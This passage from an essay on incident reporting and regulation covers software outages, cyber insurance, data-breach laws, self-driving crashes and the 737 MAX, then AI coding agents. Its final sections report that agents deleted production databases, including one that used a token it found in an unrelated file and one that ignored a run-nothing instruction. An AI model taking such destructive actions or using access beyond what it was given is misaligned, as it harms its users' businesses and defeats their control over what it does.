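GitLab shared its working notes while repairing the database and streamed the recovery on YouTube to a peak of about 5,000 viewers. This openness brought useful advice within a day. A PostgreSQL specialist wrote in EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that he had recently fixed a bug that could make the database's copying process hang, though he was not certain GitLab had run into it. Other companies using the same software could read his advice too. GitLab then changed its on-call instructions to have engineers stream every severe outage, according to Increment's *The benefits of transparency*.

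Atlassian was slower, taking nearly two days to acknowledge the outage on Twitter and a week to publish a technical explanation. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) reported that the company then put the number of affected customers at about 400. Atlassian later raised the figure to 775 and admitted that it should have communicated sooner. Its full review is detailed and candid, though, and it published follow-ups on the promised repairs that August and November. By November, it had cut the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing a delay before any site deletion took effect.

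Public post-mortems like these were the software industry's main source of feedback about accidental deletions. The industry had no equivalent of NASA's reporting system for pilots or INPO's visits to nuclear plants. Outsiders who collected incidents depended on what companies chose to publish. For example, the catalogue entry in BYU's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* is based on GitLab's own report.

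An engineer can learn more from a very good post-mortem, such as GitLab's, than from most official forms, but companies decide for themselves whether to publish one. GitLab's customers were programmers, who tend to respect a frank technical account, and Atlassian could not have hidden a two-week outage. A company with a smaller accident and less technical customers has much less reason to publish, and the public hardly ever hears about near misses. Nobody outside GitLab or Atlassian had the job of checking the repairs, and neither company mentions telling a regulator in its account.

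### Insurers' conditions after ransomware

Cyber insurance dates from the 1990s. Woods and Wolff (2024), in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, divide its development into an experimental period, a period dominated by data breaches and a period dominated by ransomware. American companies first bought it largely because new personal data laws exposed them to legal costs.

For most of that time insurers asked little of their customers. Applicants typically filled in a questionnaire about their own security, as Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues describe in *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (2017). In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore looked at whether insurers were improving security in practice. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, quotes their conclusion that insurance was a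 weak form of governance, because insurers rarely put basic security procedures into contracts and their discounts gave companies only a marginal reason to invest in security.

Competition caused much of the problem. Woods writes in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that brokers and applicants sought out the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices, so insurers who understood the risk could not use what they knew. One underwriter later recalled that a firm with "the worst controls you've ever seen" could still get cover. Hartford, the boiler insurer, had faced no such competition in its early years.

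The cyber insurance market was changed by ransomware attacks, in which criminals break into a company's computers, encrypt or steal its data, and demand payment to restore it or keep it private. From 2019 they increasingly chose large organisations and demanded larger ransoms. The most thorough account of the effect on insurers is *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on interviews with 65 people, mostly from insurance and computer security, and a workshop with 49. Ransomware claims among clients of the insurance broker Aon rose by 323% between early 2019 and late 2021. Most policyholders had no credible offline backups, so they had to choose between a long shutdown and paying the ransom. By 2020 and 2021, many of the largest American insurers were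 losing money on cyber insurance.

Insurers responded by raising prices, reducing ransomware cover and setting conditions. By 2021, nearly every organisation except the smallest needed multi-factor login and a regularly updated backup kept away from its main systems to get ransomware cover. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Insurers also commonly asked for endpoint monitoring (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack), prompt installation of security updates, and email filtering.

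Insurers enforced the conditions in several ways. Some scanned an applicant's systems from the internet and, if they found a dangerous opening, refused to quote until the applicant closed it. Others granted cover on condition that the customer introduce multi-factor login within 30 or 60 days. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to void the policy of a customer that had misdescribed its use of multi-factor login and then suffered a ransomware attack. But MacColl and colleagues also found that some insurers preferred keeping clients and market share to making payment depend on such conditions.

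These conditions were meant for attacks, although a separate backup would also help after an accidental deletion. It is hard to find out whether a backup works. If an insurer had asked GitLab in January 2017 whether it had a daily backup procedure, GitLab could truthfully have answered "yes". Only an attempt to restore the data would have revealed the empty storage folder. The broker Marsh therefore included "tested" backups in the twelve measures it told clients to have, but an insurer using a questionnaire still relies on the applicant's word.

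### Did the conditions reduce losses?

An insurer's claim rate can fall because its customers become safer or because it drops the riskier ones, and readers can't tell which happened from the published rate alone. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms. Half are careful and have a 2% chance of a successful attack each year, and half are careless and have a 6% chance. The insurer should expect 10 + 30 = 40 claims a year, a rate of 4%. If it drops the careless firms, its claim rate falls to 2%, but those firms still suffer 30 attacks a year without insurance. If it instead persuades them to become as careful as the others, its claim rate also falls to 2%, and the total number of attacks falls from 40 to 20.

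MacColl and colleagues report that some insurers turned applicants away or refused to renew existing customers. Mott and colleagues (2023), in *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place*, drew on 96 professionals and found that the tougher market had raised the security standard needed to buy cover, but might have left some organisations unable to get worthwhile cover.

There is also evidence of firms changing their behaviour. One underwriter told the RUSI researchers that his company had scanned all its customers for a serious flaw in Microsoft's email software in 2021 and found it at 750 of them. After the company phoned and emailed them, the number fell to five or six within a couple of weeks. This is an insurer's account of its own success, and some of those customers would have fixed the flaw anyway. But the fall is hard to attribute to insurers selecting safer firms, because these customers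 were already insured. Another underwriter described applicants who introduced the missing security measures and returned two or three months later to buy a policy.

The wider spread of these measures is harder to credit to insurers. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption had surged since 2023. Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, credits insurers with speeding up the adoption of multi-factor login but gives no figures. The American government was campaigning for it at the same time, and ransomware was in the news. Insurers probably had the most influence on small and medium-sized firms, which were less likely to have good security already.

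Whether the measures then prevented attacks is a separate question, and the most detailed figures come from the broker's parent company. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, analysts matched clients' security questionnaires with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They counted incidents that a client had notified to its insurer as well as paid claims. For each measure they calculated

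ratio = (probability of an incident without the measure) ÷ (probability of an incident with it).

A ratio of 2 means that firms without the measure were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Measure | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint monitoring | 2.23 | 82% |
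| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Multi-factor login for remote access, administrators and sensitive data together | 1.44 | Not given |
| Multi-factor login for administrators, considered alone | 0.85 | Not given |

The ratios are better for identifying well-run firms than for measuring what any one measure does, because the analysts did not adjust each measure for the others. The ratio for hardening may be so high because only 4% of firms lacked it, and a company that lacks something so common is probably badly run in other ways. Fixing critical flaws quickly has a lower ratio than fixing less serious ones, though it should matter more. The last row links multi-factor login for administrators to more incidents, probably because large firms, which attract more attacks, were also more likely to have it.

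The 2025 update, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, has the same problem. It reports that firms which rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of computers covered by endpoint monitoring was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach, and firms whose login methods resist phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords) had a 9% lower chance than firms whose methods do not. Because rehearsal mostly helps after an attack has succeeded, it may not be what made incidents less likely. Marsh argues that planning encourages better security in general, which is plausible, but the same result would appear if careful firms simply rehearse more.

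The 2023 study did not cover backups, because its analysts chose measures that affect how often attacks succeed and a backup mainly reduces the damage. Marsh's ratios therefore provide no evidence about backups, which are the insurers' condition that matters most for accidental deletion.

RUSI's earlier paper, from 2021, found that cyber insurance had failed to live up to expectations as a way of improving security, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber insurance failing to live up to expectations*. By 2023, MacColl and colleagues thought the market had become much better at pushing companies towards good practice, but that its effect on the number and severity of attacks was unproven. At their workshop, an executive from a specialist insurer said his company's data did not clearly show that multi-factor login made much difference. They also noted that only 7% of British businesses had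 a dedicated cyber policy, and 30% had any cyber cover, so insurers could not have raised standards across the economy on their own.

Some critics thought insurance was making ransomware worse through moral hazard, since an insured company can more easily afford to pay. MacColl and colleagues found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay, and nearly everyone they interviewed denied that insurers told victims to pay. However, criminals who found a victim's insurance policy in the stolen files did use it to demand a higher ransom.

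Cyber insurers often paid claims without finding out the cause, unlike the boiler insurers, who had learned from every explosion they paid for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes insurers as among the few organisations that can see, through claims, how security measures affect results. But MacColl and colleagues found that claims staff mainly collected financial information and often never received the technical report on what had gone wrong. Small claims did not justify the cost of a full investigation. In the United States, lawyers who managed the response to an attack often kept the investigators' findings out of written reports, in case someone sued the victim.

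### Laws on stolen and lost data

California's data-breach notification law took effect in 2003, and every American state had one by 2018. These laws mainly apply when someone accesses or obtains a copy of personal information without authorisation. The information usually has to be useful to a thief, such as a name and Social Security number. The company must tell the people affected and, in many states, the attorney general. These laws generally do not cover an accidental deletion that reveals nothing to anyone.

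Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti published the best-known study of the effect of state breach notification laws in 2011. Because states passed their laws in different years, the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that already had a law and states that did not yet have one. Using consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari used data up to 2017 and also found a slight reduction.

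The effect is small, but the comparison between states makes it better evidence than most figures on reporting laws. It may be an underestimate, because people who receive a letter about a breach are more likely to notice a theft and complain about it. The laws could have worked by prompting people to watch their bank accounts, or by pushing companies to protect data better to avoid sending an embarrassing letter. Only the pressure on companies would carry over to a duty to report deletions, since customers can do little about lost data unless they have their own copies.

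The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, takes a broader approach. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The organisation that decides how the data is used, called the controller, must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people concerned. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, called a processor, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

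European data protection authorities have explained in guidance that even a temporary loss of access to data can be a breach. In their example, a hospital that cannot reach its patients' medical records might have to cancel operations, so it would need to report the breach. A media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours probably has nothing to report.

GitLab's deletion happened about 16 months before the GDPR applied, and the American state laws did not cover it because no outsider had obtained the data. GitLab therefore probably did not have to notify any authority. If the GDPR had applied, GitLab would have had to record the loss of the 700 accounts, but it might have decided against notifying a regulator because losing a few hours of comments on software projects put nobody at much risk.

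The GDPR applied to Atlassian in 2022, when a script deleted customer data by mistake. Atlassian held most of that data on behalf of its customers, so its main duty was to notify them, but the script had also deleted the contact details it needed to reach many of them. Each customer then had to decide whether the outage endangered the people in its records, so a data protection authority might have received several hundred separate reports of the same mistake, or none.

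### Incident duties for cloud and financial firms

The GDPR does not protect a database that contains no personal data, even if the database is valuable. The EU covers some of this gap with laws about the continuity of important services. Under the first Network and Information Security Directive, adopted in 2016, a cloud company had to report an incident if its EU users lost more than 5 million user-hours of service, or if the incident met certain other criteria. Atlassian's outage would have reached that figure if 15,000 people in the EU had lost access for the full 14 days (15,000 × 24 × 14 = 5.04 million). Atlassian's review gives the number of customers, not users, and each customer could have had one user or thousands, so the review does not show whether Atlassian had to report.

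The second directive, NIS2, replaced the first in October 2024. It covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services, energy and health. They must report any significant incident, whether an attacker or an employee caused it. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The national authority or emergency response team should give initial feedback within 24 hours of receiving the first warning, where possible. Organisations may also report near misses voluntarily. Many countries were late in turning the directive into national law, and in November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 members.

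The Commission set detailed thresholds for cloud companies in October 2024. A cloud company must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. GitLab's 18-hour outage would easily have met this threshold. A company must also report if service is limited for over an hour for more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. The Atlassian deletion lasted up to two weeks but affected less than 0.4% of customers and users, so it would probably have missed this threshold. It might still have been reportable under the threshold for direct financial losses, which is €500,000, because hundreds of employees worked on the recovery.

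Banks, insurers and other financial firms have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the EU adopted in 2022 and which has applied since 17 January 2025. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as the number of clients affected, how long it lasts and how much data is lost. The table compares the main notification duties.

| Law | Who must report | Does accidental deletion count? | Time limit for telling an authority |
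|---|---|---|---|
| American state breach laws | Holders of certain personal information | Generally not | Varies by state |
| GDPR | Controllers of personal data | Yes, if it involves personal data and puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Yes, if the effects are significant | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
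| DORA | Financial firms | Yes, if the incident is major | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after learning of it, with two later reports |

Reports under DORA resemble those that American exchanges send under Regulation SCI, but DORA covers a much wider range of firms, including brokers like Knight Capital. Before any incident, a financial firm must also have a backup policy, periodically test that it can restore its data, and have contracts that oblige its software suppliers to help if an incident affects their service. GitLab was not a financial firm, but such periodic tests would have exposed its failed backups before an engineer needed them.

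## Automated driving and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2025

Reporting and testing duties, like those the EU placed on financial firms, work only if the authority receives accurate information and can act on it. American regulators had broad powers over cars and aircraft before these accidents. Arizona made little use of its powers over self-driving test cars until one killed a pedestrian in 2018. Federal regulators began requiring crash reports in 2021, and in 2023 a company left the worst part of a crash out of its reports. The Boeing 737 MAX went through years of certification, but the regulator relied on an outdated description of a system that contributed to two crashes.

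### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, only braking harder than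 Uber's limit could have prevented the collision. The system then waited one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. After that it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had chosen not to use emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

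The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had no standards for automated driving. It invited companies to send it a safety self-assessment, but did not require one or publish an evaluation of those it received. By November 2019 only 16 companies had sent one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona required no application if somebody sat in the car. In December 2016 California had cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona.

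The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. A duty to report crashes would probably not have prevented this one. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block, and some operators had encountered them. An examiner who asked how the software handled such people would have learned that it could not anticipate them.

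The NTSB therefore recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them, and that Arizona review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests. Pennsylvania had begun a similar review in July 2018. Its scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each of them for more information before granting a permit. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 it had not changed its rules for other companies.

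### The Standing General Order

The federal government's next binding step was NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which dealt with crashes that had already happened. NHTSA issued it on 29 June 2021, using an existing power to demand reports from anyone. Its older reporting rules were of little use for this. Under those rules, manufacturers filed reports quarterly, had to include a death only if somebody alleged a defect, and did not say whether the car had an automated system, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

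The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed but needs the driver's full attention. NHTSA names the companies that must report, 106 of them in 2026. They must report a crash that meets the criteria if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched itself off just before impact.

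Each report identifies the vehicle and describes the road, the damage, the worst injury and what happened. The table compares the version of the order that NHTSA issued in April 2023 with the one that took effect in June 2025, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Type of crash | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 1 day, with an update after 10 days | 5 days |
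| Airbag deployment only | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away only | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
| Other crashes, automated driving only | Monthly | Monthly, but not if the damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the automated car |

NHTSA can use the reports to look for patterns among crashes that seem trivial individually. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes a 2026 case in which NHTSA identified 16 crashes in Texas of cars using Avride's software, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August to correct the software. NHTSA may not have learned of all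 16 crashes from reports under the order, but it calls those reports a primary source of information about possible defects in such systems.

The reports are much less useful for ranking companies. When NHTSA first published figures in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver assistance crashes. Tesla had a large number of such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, other manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. As with pilots' reports to NASA, the count depends partly on how many events go unreported, and here mileage matters too:

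reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about.

The order does not require any of the three. Suppose one manufacturer learns of every crash and reports 90 over 100 million miles, while another learns of only half of its crashes and reports 30 over 20 million miles. The first had 0.9 crashes per million miles. The second had 60 crashes, or 3 per million miles, although it sent in a third as many reports.

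Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. In 2025, the company's researchers found that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence for Waymo, but a company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage. Virginia's transport department (VDOT) pointed out in a 2026 comment to NHTSA that California requires automated driving operators to report their mileage.

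### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The next day Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole event. But neither its written report that day nor its ten-day update mentioned the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had learned of it from another government agency and had barred Cruise from operating without a driver on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired to investigate found that staff had played the video over a poor internet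 connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. For two years it also had to report its miles driven in each postal district, which NHTSA does not ask of other companies, along with its software updates and known traffic violations. In a separate criminal case in November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

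These sums were small for a subsidiary on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the California permit did Cruise far more damage. It suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Fortune (2024) recounts, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The Cruise case also helps assess the longest-debated change of 2025, which extended the reporting deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five. NHTSA said the one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often did not start for several days. Companies also tended to phone about notable crashes anyway. The extension seems reasonable, since Cruise filed its report on time and the problem was what the report omitted. A longer deadline gives companies more time to establish the facts, but also to decide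 how to present them.

### The order in 2026

NHTSA kept the order unchanged in 2026 after receiving 14 comments, most of which supported extending it. It expects about 9,600 reports a year. Companies may still ask the agency to keep confidential the narrative, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found that redactions left it unclear what the public could learn from the federal records. NHTSA sees the full text, so redaction mainly prevents outsiders from checking the agency's work.

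Near misses are a larger gap. The order does not require an operator to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because there was no crash. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded Waymo's cars doing this. Waymo changed its software, but reports of the problem continued. In November, federal regulators were examining whether the change had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

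NHTSA is also planning the standards that were missing in 2018. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define what an automated vehicle must be able to do on the road and how to test it, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. For now, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can only audit the certification afterwards. It opened such an audit of Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, the day the car began commercial service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some federal standards as inapplicable.

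### How the 737 MAX won approval

An airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers, a stricter rule than the one for cars. But American law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Like any certifier paid by the company it certifies, these employees had a conflict of interest, and they also depended on Boeing for promotion.

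The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counteract this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

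In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilot corrected it, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA still listed the 0.6-degree limit. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers assessing the risk did not have an updated analysis.

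Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within a few seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test, but no one told the FAA.

The FAA group that set pilot training had even less information. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the change to MCAS. The group left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals did not explain the system. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short because it had promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator sessions.

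### Why the Lion Air crash did not prevent the next one

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut the power to the tail's motor and landed safely. Their report mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but not the warning that had shaken the controls throughout the flight, or the switches they had used to regain control. Engineers cleared the aircraft to fly. The next morning the same fault caused it to crash into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

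Within nine days, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for cutting power to the tail's motor. Boeing started to redesign the software. In a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that November, an American captain called the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient".

In December the FAA estimated that without a software change, the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, or roughly one every two or three years. The estimate assumed that, with the new instructions, 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

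On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after take-off. The crew cut the power to the tail as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Reporting did give the FAA a plausible account of the danger within weeks of the Lion Air crash, but the agency still relied on Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, when new evidence linked the two flights, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

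Airlines also insured their aircraft and their liability to passengers, and Boeing insured itself against claims. Such policies usually require a valid airworthiness certificate, so insurers relied on the FAA's judgment. They had little chance of discovering the problem with MCAS when even the pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

### The reforms of 2020

Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare readings from both sensors, push the nose down only once per event, and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

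That December, Congress changed the certification rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to those systems. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a new safety-critical feature. It also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers who pressure them face penalties. The act protected whistleblowers at manufacturers and authorised money for the FAA to hire engineers and human behaviour specialists.

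No MAX has crashed because of MCAS since, but the redesign is enough to explain that, so it is harder to give the wider reforms credit. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and the NTSB blamed both Boeing's management and ineffective FAA oversight. This was a manufacturing fault, while the 2020 act mostly concerned design. The FAA then limited Boeing's production and posted more inspectors in the factory. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates, alternating weekly with the FAA's own inspectors, which should let the FAA compare its findings with Boeing's.

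### Information, staff and the power to stop

Arizona and the FAA both had the power to stop use. Arizona used it within eight days of a death, but could not act earlier because nobody there was reviewing Uber's plans. The FAA had engineers and many documents, but the documents came from Boeing and were out of date on the point that mattered. California acted decisively against Cruise once it knew the facts, but it had to learn about the dragging from another agency.

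An outside controller therefore needs some information that the company has not selected or summarised. In the Cruise case this was the video. For the MAX it could have come from simulator tests run by the FAA and a rule requiring a new safety assessment whenever Boeing increased what MCAS could do. Both would have required staff who understood why a change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees mattered.

There is a good argument for delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA would have needed far more staff to check everything itself. An international panel that reviewed the MAX in 2019 did not recommend ending it. But the FAA can let the manufacturer check familiar parts and check the new and dangerous ones itself, which is roughly what Congress chose in 2020.

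Good information also makes it easier for a regulator to order a product stopped. Grounding the MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion, and a regulator that is unsure of its evidence will hesitate to impose a loss that large. Stopping an AI agent would usually cost less, but the authority would also have to rely on the maker's account. If it could obtain the database host's logs, it could compare them with the maker's report, as NHTSA could compare Cruise's report with the video.

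## What Replit and PocketOS had to report, July 2025 to June 2026

A regulator can compare a company's report with the host's logs only if somebody has to file a report. In April 2026, nine months after the Replit deletion, another agent deleted the live database of a small American company called PocketOS. None of the five American and European reporting laws that seem most relevant clearly required anyone to report either accident to an authority.

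### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data on its servers.

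The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway. Deleting the volume required a token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single `volumeDelete` command, which Railway's system ran without requiring confirmation.

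The backups that Crane could see disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. His most recent separate copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps its own off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. The data probably came from one of these. PocketOS seems to have lost no data permanently, but it and its customers had a weekend of disruption.

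Before the accident, when a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours and the customer could cancel it, but deletion commands sent by a program took effect at once. Within about a week of the accident, Railway extended the delay to those commands. Railway (2026) attributes the change to the accident in its announcement of 1 May, so the link between accident and repair is clearer than at Replit.

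Tom's Hardware had found no statement from the other two companies, Cursor and Anthropic, when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not stop destructive commands. He also pointed out that a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in the tool's planning-only mode in December 2025, after an agent ignored an instruction to run nothing.

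Some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. According to Information Age, he replied that he had not given the agent access and that it had found the access. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it, but Crane says Railway never warned him how powerful the token was. He also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but concedes that the easiest choice gave a token more access than it needed.

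### What Railway knew beforehand

Replit's remedy, separate databases for development and live use, had been public since July 2025. It would not have protected PocketOS, which already had separate environments, because the agent got from one to the other with a token that covered both. An authority that had investigated Replit might have asked every host which commands immediately destroy live data, or it might only have recommended separate databases.

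Railway's customers had given it a more specific warning. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, a customer sent the same `volumeDelete` command for the wrong volume and lost a production database (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website. The thread mentions neither an agent nor any recovery. Since Railway later recovered PocketOS's data after the same command, it might have been able to recover this customer's data too. Around March, another customer complained that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database's disk when asked to analyse a connection error (johanstivenrengifo, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*).

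Railway therefore had the information it needed, and the repair was simple enough to finish within days once Crane's post had spread. It lacked a strong reason to hurry, and no outside body could give it one. Crane did not know what the token could do, but warning every customer about the danger would have been a poor substitute for removing it.

An authority with the power to order the change might still have acted too late if it had waited for the complaint of 13 April, since even the six weeks between the near miss at Dulles and the TWA crash were not enough. But an inspector could have found the problem much earlier, because Railway's documentation already described the difference between the two routes.

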